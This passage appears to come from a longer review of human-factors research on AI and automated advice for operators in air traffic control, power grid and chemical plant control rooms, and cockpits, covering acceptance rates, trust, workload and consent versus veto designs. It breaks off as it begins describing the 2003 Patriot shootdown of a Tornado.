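Spangler and colleagues restricted the trial to priority 2 patients to limit the harm from bad advice, though EU law classes software that sets dispatch priorities as high-risk whatever the patients' condition. The results may not carry over to priority 1 calls, where a wrong choice could be fatal and a dispatcher might be less willing to accept a mark without an explanation. They may also not carry over to most Swedish centres, which, as Holmström and colleagues point out, do not have nurses answering every call. Spangler and colleagues think the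 tool would be more helpful to less-trained staff, who would make more errors without it. That is plausible, but the software relies on what call-takers ask and write down, and poorer notes could make its suggestions worse.

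## Conflict-resolution suggestions for air traffic controllers

Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to pass too close together. At cruising height, the rules typically require 5 nautical miles between them horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. To resolve a conflict, the controller changes the heading, altitude or speed of one or both aircraft. Software can suggest a change, which the controller accepts or rejects. Like the Swedish dispatchers, controllers choose among several workable actions. But they can check a suggestion against the radar picture, while the dispatchers could not see their patients.

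Most conflicts have more than one safe solution, so a controller may dislike a suggestion that would work. Much of the research is therefore about whether controllers accept advice more readily when the software solves conflicts the way they do.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In an experiment by the European project MUFASA, described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved a set of simulated conflicts by hand. About two weeks later, they returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. In fact, half of its suggestions were replays of the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and the other half were a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers had rotated the traffic picture and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

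Each suggestion stayed on the screen for up to 15 seconds:

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepted | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejected | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*. Westin gives 64 (25%), which fits the total of 337 acceptances among 512 suggestions.

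Under the time condition p × T > o, a replay saves time if solving the conflict by hand takes more than about 6.5 seconds (4.9 ÷ 0.75). A colleague's solution saves time if it takes more than about 10.4 seconds. Suggestions that match the controller's style can therefore save time on somewhat quicker tasks, as long as an accepted suggestion needs no further attention.

Familiarity may not explain the whole difference. The researchers picked colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controller's own, and Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers had already found the better solution, the contrasting one would often have been worse.

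Traffic affected acceptance about as much as style did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin thinks time pressure may have led them to stop evaluating suggestions too early, but busy controllers also have more reason to welcome help. The trial can't separate these explanations because every suggestion was safe, and the researchers had told the controllers so. It measured a in the error formula, the share of right advice that operators follow, but not b, the share of wrong advice they follow.

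The simulation was also much simpler than real air traffic control. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, there was no wind, and the traffic moved at four times its normal speed. The trial included both consent and veto designs, but controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out. The researchers therefore found no difference between the designs and pooled the results.

### Why reject a solution you once chose?

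In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons why controllers reject automated advice: they solve conflicts inconsistently, they distrust machines, or the display makes the advice hard to understand. The participants were 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees.

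To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same disguised conflict four times. Eleven controllers each kept to one broad strategy: seven always turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, and four always turned one to pass in front. The details varied much more, with only three controllers always choosing the same aircraft and turning it to the right.

In the test of distrust, the five experienced controllers received suggestions labelled as coming from either a human controller or a machine. They accepted 19 of 20, which left too few rejections to compare the two labels. Some admitted accepting suggestions they disagreed with. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. This hints at some distrust of machines, but it doesn't show that distrust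 caused the rejections in MUFASA.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were blocked at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds. Trainees found the second version easier to understand but accepted suggestions equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Westin and colleagues present this as a replication of MUFASA's main result, but a difference of two suggestions is far too small to support that claim.

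Inconsistency was the best-supported explanation, though the support is indirect. The published results don't show whether the less consistent controllers were the ones who rejected their own solutions. A rough calculation suggests that the inconsistency would have to be considerable. If controllers always accept a suggestion that matches their current preference, and accept any other at the 56.6% rate for colleagues' solutions, then a 75% acceptance rate for replays implies that only about 42% of replays matched what the controller wanted. That much inconsistency is hard to believe for broad strategies but quite possible for details such as which aircraft to turn and how far.

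Westin and colleagues also suggest that MUFASA may have matched the wrong features. If a controller cares about passing behind the other aircraft but has no fixed preference about which one to turn, a replay that copies the choice of aircraft may not capture what matters to that controller.

### Personal, average and optimal suggestions

A later project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with suggestions from software. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports a final analysis of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, out of 34 who took part. The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give the number of participants as 36 in the text and 35 in the abstract.

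Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they repeatedly handled two of those conflicts with three kinds of suggestions. A personal suggestion followed the controller's own habits, a group suggestion followed the participants' average habits, and an optimal suggestion was designed to keep the aircraft apart with the smallest detour. The controllers could accept a suggestion as it was or change it first, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

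The researchers had planned to train a separate machine-learning model for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few, so they based the personal suggestions on patterns in each controller's solutions instead. Only the group model had enough training examples to work adequately.

The results differed between countries and even between conflicts:

| Trial | Suggestions with the highest agreement ratings | Response time and workload |
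|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal | No significant effect |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference | Workload rose as suggestions moved away from personal habits |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimal | Faster responses to personal than to group suggestions |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | No significant effect |

Acceptance followed a similar pattern. In Italy's conflict A, controllers generally accepted optimal suggestions unchanged and adjusted the heading in the other suggestions. In both Swedish conflicts, they generally accepted personal suggestions unchanged and often altered the optimal ones. The workload effect in Italy was weak (p = 0.044), and no two kinds of suggestion differed significantly.

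The definition of "optimal" differed between the two countries. The Italian version proposed a small, early turn that would keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the conflict. The Swedish version intervened later and aimed for a separation of more than 10 nautical miles. Controllers may simply have preferred the Italian solutions, regardless of their own habits.

The distance between the aircraft seems to have mattered more than the label. Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimal suggestion, and the closer group generally responded better. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. The researchers report eleven significant differences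 between the groups, one in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about four among the 84 comparisons that their measures and conditions allowed, so the pattern is probably real but its details are unreliable.

MAHALO also varied how much the software explained. The least detailed display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of safe and blocked headings, and the fullest added a sentence giving the reason and the intended separation. More explanation had no significant overall effect, and if anything it made responses slightly less favourable. This may be because a controller who learns that the software is aiming for 10 miles of separation can see that 7 would be enough.

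Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that a system does not need to explain itself as long as it is doing the right thing. That advice is hard to apply because a controller needs some way to tell whether the system is doing the right thing. The mixed results also don't fully support their guideline that controllers are more likely to accept personalised suggestions.

### A busier simulation at the FAA

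MUFASA and MAHALO used short scenes with one planned conflict each, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested suggestions in 50-minute runs. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, had 12 controllers work in pairs, one on the radar position and one assisting. In each run, traffic rose from about a third of the level that normally triggers a sector-load warning to one and a half times that level. The suggestions were available to both controllers, only to the assistant, or to neither.

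Workload ratings, flight time and flight distance did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But fewer short-term conflict alerts went off when suggestions were available, and Hah and colleagues conclude that the controllers were resolving potential conflicts sooner. This is a plausible benefit that total flight time would not show.

The new tool was compared with a strong baseline. Even without suggestions, the software warned of conflicts and coloured its menu entries to show which headings, levels and speeds were conflict-free. The suggestions mainly added a ranking and some two-step solutions, such as a turn followed by a return to the route.

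The suggestions also added work. Most controllers thought the menus contained too much information and took too many steps. Sometimes the tool recommended a level normally used by traffic going the other way, so controllers ignored the advice and lost time looking for another.

Some of the FAA's controllers found the tool less useful when they were very busy, whereas controllers in MUFASA accepted more suggestions in heavy traffic. The difference in design probably explains this. MUFASA showed one solution on the screen with two buttons, but the FAA's controllers had to open a menu and read it.

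All the participants said they had received too little training. Workload ratings fell from day to day in every condition, and fell faster with the suggestions. Hah and colleagues assume that a longer experiment would have shown lower workload with the suggestions than without them. This is reasonable, but a steeper fall over three test days is weak evidence for it, especially as the controllers handled the same traffic each time under different call signs.

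### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The JARVIS project set up a more direct test of whether software should imitate controllers. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight controllers with more than ten years' experience took part in a session in March 2025 at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. They worked with conflict detection alone, with detection plus suggestions from AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with detection plus suggestions based on expert judgement. The organisers said at the time that it was too early to give results. That June, ENAC also hosted simulations for another project, HYPERSOLVER, which measured workload, trust and awareness of the traffic (ENAC, 2025).

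AWARE is an AI assistant that researchers tried out with controllers in Malmö in November 2025. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes its conflict tool, which uses fixed rules instead of machine learning. The tool ranks the possible solutions and shows one beside the aircraft, and the controller left-clicks to accept it or right-clicks to cancel it.

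Before showing a suggestion, the tool allows for the controller's response time by checking whether the manoeuvre would still be safe if it started immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. This seems sensible because, although MUFASA's controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, the trainees in the follow-up took a median of 10 to 13 seconds to respond to a colleague's solution.

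AWARE has an advisory mode and an execution mode, in which the software carries out the manoeuvre after a 30-second notice. The description does not make clear whether the software acts if the controller says nothing. In interviews, nine controllers from several organisations strongly preferred assistance to full automation, largely because they remain legally responsible for the aircraft. They wanted to try out solutions before issuing an instruction and, when traffic allowed, to see several alternatives. Some would accept a single suggestion under high workload if they trusted the system.

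The researchers designed the tool to imitate controllers' reasoning, but it could not propose a speed change or a turn onto a new heading, which the controllers said they often try early. It relied partly on level changes, which they regard as more intrusive. It is difficult to build a tool that imitates controllers in general when practice differs between sectors and much of it is unwritten.

The interviews also revealed extra work that response times don't measure. A controller might take five seconds to accept an unfamiliar solution, such as letting two aircraft pass 7 miles apart, and then spend several minutes checking on them because the solution feels wrong. Pérez-Castán and colleagues report no acceptance or error rates, so the amount of extra work is unknown.

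### Speed against an independent check

A suggestion that copies a controller's habits can save time, but it is a poor check on the controller's judgement. Software that imitated a controller perfectly, including the mistakes, would give wrong advice exactly when the controller would have been wrong anyway. The error rate would stay at e, or 10% in the earlier examples, whether the controller accepted or rejected the advice.

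Suppose the software is also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of the controller. If the controller follows 90% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, the error formula gives a total of 7.3%. This improvement depends on the controller telling good suggestions from bad. If the controller followed both equally often, the total would return to 10%. An independent suggestion is therefore useful when disagreement makes the controller look again. Some of the extra second that MUFASA's controllers spent on colleagues' solutions may have gone to this checking.

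Real imitation would be less exact. A model of a controller's usual practice could still catch a momentary slip, such as overlooking a third aircraft when tired, but not a habitual mistake, which it might make harder to notice by appearing to confirm it. Westin warns that matching an operator's style can win trust regardless of how well the system performs. This risk is probably greatest in heavy traffic, when controllers accept more suggestions and may check them less. None of the trials tested this risk with unsafe suggestions.

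Personal models also have practical drawbacks. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a study in which researchers recorded more than 570 conflicts to model just two controllers, and the models covered only heading changes. Controllers also hand traffic over to colleagues, who have to understand what is happening and why, and a solution tailored to one controller may confuse the next.

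The survey describes a study in which controllers liked suggestions in their own style best, a blend of personal and efficient solutions almost as much, and purely efficient suggestions least. As a compromise, Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's style and gradually making it less personal as trust develops. This could help controllers learn better solutions, but the advice would no longer be the kind they had learned to trust, so they should at least know when it changes.

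Acceptance is a poor measure of success for any of these designs, because controllers might judge a solution by its familiarity rather than its quality. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) instead assess AI agents with the regulated simulator tests that trainee controllers take, and involve human experts in the evaluation. An organisation could use such a test to check the quality of suggestions before asking whether controllers like them.

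The most promising use of personal style is probably narrow. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend personalising the intended separation but otherwise aiming for the best solution. Software could first rule out unsafe manoeuvres, ignoring the controller's habits, and then use those habits to choose among the rest. It might still copy an inefficient habit, but it would not propose an unsafe manoeuvre as long as it predicted the aircraft's paths correctly. However, the controllers interviewed for AWARE said that wind and speed restrictions often make aircraft deviate from their predicted paths, and that they add 2 to 5 miles to the required separation partly for this reason.

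## AI advice in power grid and chemical plant control rooms

The air traffic controllers who spoke to the AWARE researchers wanted to see several solutions whenever traffic allowed. Power grid operators often have time for this, because they plan for many problems hours ahead. At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, the GridOptions tool gives operators a set of plans to choose from. At Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss grid, operators hardly used their software's advice, and the software now acts without their approval.

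### Several switching plans instead of one

GridOptions addresses congestion, when part of the grid has to carry more power than it safely can. If operators do nothing, failures can spread from line to line and cause a blackout. Operators can often relieve the overload by changing the connections inside a substation to reroute power. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes this as a cheap and flexible remedy, and reports that even simple switching strategies from GridOptions could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. Good strategies are hard to find by hand because a single switch can change power flows in complex ways.

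The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead. It scores each plan on several objectives, including grid security and the plan's complexity, and is designed to keep plans that differ from one another. For example, one plan might remove all of an overload with five switching actions, while another removes most of it with two. The operator chooses the trade-off that suits the day, then arranges the switching by telephone. *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions*, a paper by the tool's developers, describes the plans as a significant improvement on the strategies that operators already knew.

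The designers object to a single proposal because an operator who can only accept or reject it may accept without looking (over-reliance) or reject a sound plan over one detail (under-reliance). They argue that showing several plans makes the operator compare them, and therefore look at the evidence. It also lets an operator who dislikes one plan choose another instead of giving up on the tool. The second argument seems stronger. Controllers in MUFASA rejected about a quarter of their own earlier solutions, quite possibly over details such as which aircraft to turn, and a second option might have helped in some of those cases.

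But all the plans come from the same forecast and the same model of the grid. If the forecast underestimates tomorrow's wind power, every plan may leave the same line overloaded, and comparing the plans won't reveal the problem. Operators could also fall into the habit of picking the plan at the top of the table.

Operators also need time to choose among the plans an AI tool proposes. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) break down one use of GridOptions into 20 steps: six actions, seven things to look at and seven decisions. The operator studies the forecast for the grid as it stands and finds the congested hours and overloaded elements before opening the proposed plans. At the Keystroke-Level Model's 1.2 seconds for each look or decision and 1.3 seconds for each point and click, the sequence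 takes about 25 seconds. The real figure must be higher, since weighing up two plans takes longer than the model allows for a decision. This delay hardly matters when the congestion is six hours away, but it would matter a great deal at a dispatch desk.

### An evaluation with eight operators and no bad advice

All eight of TenneT's senior operators, the tool's entire user group, took part in the 2025 evaluation. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. The average task success score was 90 out of 100, and nobody failed a task. Four operators completed everything without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

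The researchers listed the correct actions in advance and recorded whether operators found them on the interface. The figure of 90 therefore means that operators can use the tool. No group did the same work without it, so the study did not test whether the tool helps operators choose better plans or choose them faster.

Trust was moderate, at 69.2 out of 100. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help with their work.

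Only three operators rated workload and usability. The researchers chose two who had excelled in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the ratings, and one who had done less well as a check. All three rated workload at 0 out of 100, which probably reflects the tasks more than the tool. Ratings at the bottom of the scale can't distinguish a good interface from a very good one.

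None of this tests the designers' claim about reliance. Researchers can observe over-reliance only if the AI sometimes proposes bad plans that operators could accept, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situations in which the AI's solution was less than ideal. They also note that a high workload might have changed the results. Under-reliance would have been easier to study, but the test would have needed a second group that received a single proposal to accept or reject.

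TenneT would struggle to run the full test alone. Suppose operators follow 60% of bad advice when they see one proposal, and the options design cuts this to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires roughly 190 cases of bad advice, or about 24 for each of the eight operators, even if every case counts as independent. Few people would keep trusting a tool that had given them bad advice 24 times in a simulator. A realistic test would need operators from several grid companies.

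The three operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers had expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it is sensible when the plan is right, but an operator checking the drawing might notice an unfamiliar switch in an otherwise familiar plan, so this small finding deserves a follow-up.

### Fewer plans as time runs out

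The options design may not survive the move to urgent decisions. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in two sessions and found that the pressure of time rises as an event approaches, while uncertainty about it falls. They propose a different way of working for each stage:

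| Stage | Uncertainty | What operator and software should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Day ahead | High | Families of plans for different weather forecasts |
| Later the same day | Medium | A set of plans to adopt in stages as conditions change |
| Real time | Low | One plan, as fast as possible |

In the real-time example, a piece of equipment fails unexpectedly, and the operator tells the software which region to concentrate on and gives it five minutes to search. This improves on the present GridOptions, in which advice flows only from software to operator, because the operator has some influence over the answer before it appears. But the search produces a single plan, which the operator must then accept or reject in a hurry. Offering several options may protect against automation bias, though mainly when operators have time to think and need that protection least.

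Koster and colleagues present a design but did not measure its effects. Much of the research on control rooms is at this stage. AI4REALNET, the EU project that supported the GridOptions evaluation, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. Its report for the year to September 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* (CORDIS), describes 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures, and protocols for assessing operators' trust and workload, but gives no results from grid or rail operators.

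*Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examines in detail 25 papers published since 2015. Only 11 involved users in assessing the tool, and only two concerned railways. Two of the 25 describe the same chemical plant experiment, so the count slightly overstates the evidence.

### From unused advice to automatic activation at Swissgrid

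Swissgrid has to keep electricity generation and consumption equal at all times. When they differ, it activates control energy, which means paying for extra generation or for a reduction. It prefers to use manually activated reserves first and keep automatic ones for critical situations. Swissgrid's project page *Optimizer Autopilot* says that operators have hardly any time during a busy shift to analyse which market is cheapest.

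Swissgrid first built a tool that advised its operators. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on Swissgrid's website, Steiner writes that operators hardly used it, partly because it took up so much time. They also doubted that a machine could improve on what they had done for decades. Swissgrid brought in a team of interns to help in the control room and increase usage. Then, between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into the Optimizer Autopilot, which forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them by itself. Operators oversee it and regularly check the results.

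This is an example of the time condition. The advice may have been good, but a busy operator didn't have the time needed to handle it, o, and the interns in effect supplied that time. Automatic activation reduces o to zero, but it also removes the operator's chance to stop a bad decision beforehand, so the error rate becomes the software's own, w, unless somebody notices the mistake afterwards. The Autopilot is at level 7 or above on the ten-level list, where no prompt comes before the action.

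Steiner says the teams' common goal is to maximize the usage rate. Full automation meets that goal by definition, whether or not its decisions are good.

Nearly all the known results concern money, and they come from Swissgrid itself. Swissgrid reports that the Autopilot has saved tens of millions of francs. According to Swissgrid's *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026), procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, a drop of about CHF 222 million, or a third. The company credits this mainly to better procurement processes and the Autopilot together. If the Autopilot saved tens of millions, it accounts for less than half of the drop.

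Even the smaller figure is hard to check, because the grid was also easier to balance. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024. The average imbalance was similar, but the largest imbalances in the two directions shrank from 1,079 and 1,400 megawatts to 758 and 959. Another slide describes the costs of balancing energy over the same period as constant, although the average price of the automatic reserve had risen sharply. Costs could have stayed constant because the Autopilot was already avoiding the expensive reserve, as it should, or because there were fewer emergencies to pay for. A fair estimate would require running the old decision rules on the 2025 data and comparing the costs.

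Swissgrid's public accounts don't include an error rate, a count of operator interventions or a measure of workload. The same meeting's agenda lists a talk on the Autopilot's challenges "under Stress", so Swissgrid's staff evidently know of some difficulties.

Automating the choice of market for control energy may still be reasonable, because operators activate this energy repeatedly and a wrong choice will usually waste money without endangering the grid. A bad switching plan, by contrast, could overload a line. It is less clear whether operators can supervise software that is nearly always right. When the monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event, students who had the aid were far more likely to miss it than students who watched the gauges without one.

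### Four kinds of guidance in a failing chemical plant

The most detailed control room experiments took place in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with a few doctoral candidates and professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, each participant dealt with three faults, always in the same order:

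- A pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A temperature controller fails, alarms pile up, and the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating.

The plant had 80 alarms, some of them there only as a nuisance. Four equal groups received different help. The ratings in the table are averages on a five-point scale for the third and hardest fault:

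| Alarms | Guidance | Help in telling which alarms mattered | Help from the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | Paper procedures | 2.19 | 3.62 |
| Coloured by priority | Paper procedures | 4.14 | 3.48 |
| Coloured by priority | Procedures on screen | 3.68 | 3.32 |
| Coloured by priority | Procedures on screen and AI suggestions | 3.62 | 3.10 |

Alarm colour made the clearest difference to the ratings, but people without coloured alarms were bound to give a low rating to help they did not have. Their behaviour is better evidence. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) that this group reacted more slowly than the others, opened more displays than it needed and chose alarms by trial and error. Showing alarms in three colours may therefore be a cheaper first improvement than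 adding an AI adviser.

Adding AI suggestions to on-screen procedures did not significantly change how people rated the procedures for any of the three faults. This is weak evidence about the AI because people were asked about the procedures, which some in the AI group hardly consulted.

### How the plant's adviser worked

The suggestions came from two models. The first, an influence diagram, represents the plant's physics, the possible faults and the value of each outcome. For each available action, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then proposes the action with the highest total. It recommends ranges, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The second model, which learned to control the plant by trial and error, supplies an exact figure, such as 5.6. The system displays the exact figure if it falls within the first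 model's range, and otherwise displays the range.

Each suggestion gave the probable cause of the fault and a short list of actions, next to a button that blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants clicked the button to acknowledge the advice and then carried it out by hand, so the software only gave advice (level 4). It could identify a fault before the first alarm sounded.

### Faster responses but similar outcomes

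Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compare a group that had AI suggestions with a group that had only on-screen procedures. They give the total as 47 people, but the two groups, 25 and 23, add up to 48. People with the AI took their first action sooner, finished sooner, triggered fewer alarms and kept their control settings closer to those the procedures prescribed. The gains in speed were statistically significant for the first two faults but not for the third.

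Yet the AI made little difference to the plant's final condition, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor. Overall performance was rated better with the AI, but the researchers based that rating largely on recovery time, so it is not a separate benefit. Speed still has some value, since a slower response might have ended badly in a plant with less margin for error.

Part of the speed may have come from the early warning rather than the advice. A participant who learns of a fault before the alarm can act sooner than one who waits for the alarm, even if the warning contains no recommendation. A fifth group with early warnings and ordinary procedures would have separated the two effects.

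The AI was least useful when alarms accumulated. In the third scenario, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The best cooling temperature kept changing, so participants had to repeatedly read and enter a new figure. Each change takes time, during which other alarms go unanswered. For such cases, Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software take control or handling the fault manually. Letting the software take control makes more sense for the changing temperature, provided that the operator can still see what the software is doing.

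The AI group rated its workload slightly lower, but the difference in the overall index was not significant. Only frustration was clearly lower.

The AI group seems to have been less aware of the plant's state. At three points in each scenario, an observer asked participants which alarm came first, why it had gone off and what their action would change, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower, but a questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference. The abstract by Abbas and colleagues lists increased awareness among the findings, which contradicts their results.

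It is reasonable to suspect that people understand less when they follow a short list than when they work through the diagnosis, but the size of any loss of awareness is unknown because the two groups did not take the same test. The observers' script for the AI group included questions on what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Some participants in this group were also asked their first question in the second minute, while most people in the other groups were not asked one until about the sixth. Participants who acknowledged more suggestions scored higher, as one would expect if some of the questions were about the suggestions.

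### Missed suggestions and competing instructions

Several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, and many forgot to acknowledge it. Some skipped crucial steps while following one. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to read them. This was sensible, because a short list saves the most time when the alternative is a long document.

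Participants who tried to follow the AI's list and the procedure at the same time sometimes got confused. The list left out steps that were in the procedure, so the two appeared to conflict, and participants then tended to abandon the AI. In Copenhagen a dispatcher had to weigh an alert against a caller's description, whereas here both sets of instructions came from the control room. A display that marked the suggested steps within the full procedure would probably prevent much of this confusion.

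Amazu and colleagues recommend that control rooms not show suggestions immediately. Operators would first rely on their own judgement and ask for advice if they got stuck. Advice on request suits a plant because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem. But waiting for a request would lose the AI's early warning, which may have been its main contribution. The software could instead announce the fault at once and show the recommended action only on request. The experiment did not test either arrangement.

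A system could also offer help only to operators who are about to fail. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the plant's readings, its alarms and the participants' clicks, and it identified failures in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. The model would need a trial with new people in other plants before anyone used it to time interruptions.

### From students to licensed operators

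An experienced operator would probably save less time than these students did, because someone who has run a plant for ten years may recognise a failed pressure controller in seconds. In technical support, too, the most skilled agents gained least. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment with nuclear plant procedures in which a support tool cut both errors and decision time by 25%, but the 32 participants were also graduate students.

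Experienced operators may also use the advice less. Abbas and colleagues examined six participants individually and found that those more familiar with industry tended to prefer the screen procedures, while the least experienced participant relied on the AI. This evidence is inconclusive because the six were students who rated their own familiarity, but Swissgrid's operators reacted in much the same way to their advisory tool.

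The effect on errors is harder to generalize to licensed operators. The researchers treated the AI's control settings as optimal, so they measured how people use good advice but not b, the share of wrong advice that people follow. Licensed operators would have more knowledge, which could help them catch a bad suggestion. But the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had the relevant knowledge, and could state the correct rule afterwards.

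Operators in real control rooms also usually work in teams, watch larger panels and know the quirks of their own equipment, and these differences could help or hurt. Amazu and colleagues list the lack of actual control room operators and the single simulated plant among their study's limitations, and note that it could not measure lasting effects. Those effects may matter most for awareness. Following the list without understanding the fault does a student little harm, but an operator who does so for several years may be unable to diagnose a fault that the software's designers left out.

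## Approval and veto in aircraft, drone and missile control

The chemical plant's adviser left every action to the operator, but aircraft and weapons software often carries out the action itself, so the operator can only approve or stop it. Aviation researchers call the consent design management by consent and the veto design management by exception. The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

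### Pilots who approved the wrong descent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works as a check. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions on route, altitude and speed. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

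Some of the conflicts in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) came from the clearance itself, which either broke another flight constraint or was impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Others arose when the automation carried out a clearance in a way the pilot did not want, by doing less than expected, doing more, or doing the task in an unexpected way.

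Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did worse when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss such a problem when the automation did more than they expected.

According to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), pilots in automated cockpits mostly look for the changes they expect. This lets them notice when an expected change is missing, but gives them no reason to look for an extra one. For example, some flight computers delete the stored altitude limits when the pilot selects a different runway, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply, but pilots who accept the new runway often don't notice that the computer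 has deleted them.

A confirmation message could list these side effects, but pilots would have to pick them out. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that showed an error missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Automation that saves pilots work can also remove a check on errors. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, software loaded clearances straight into the flight computer. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, probably because they no longer entered the altitude themselves. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene, and some tried to fix an autopilot that was working normally.

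Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as one would expect, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Telling operators to be suspicious of the software may therefore not make them better at catching its mistakes. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and have a poorer idea of what it will do.

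### Consent and veto with up to four drones

Olson and Sarter's pilots all worked under consent, so their mistakes don't show whether a veto would have been better. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two designs with manual control in 2002. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The software's advice was always right for some of them and right 95% of the time for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which version they had.

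Participants performed clearly better with consent than with veto or manual control. The effect of each design on their workload ratings depended on the accuracy of the advice and the number of drones. Twelve participants are too few to establish how these factors interact, especially since each participant received advice at only one level of accuracy.

Consent may have worked best here because it takes less work than flying by hand, and each action waits until the operator has dealt with it. With a veto, an operator who is busy with one drone can miss the chance to correct another. But these drones were not under fire, and waiting for approval only reduced efficiency somewhat, whereas the same wait in missile defence can lead to deaths.

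### One minute to identify a Tornado

Patriot is an American missile system that uses radar and software to track and classify objects in the air. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

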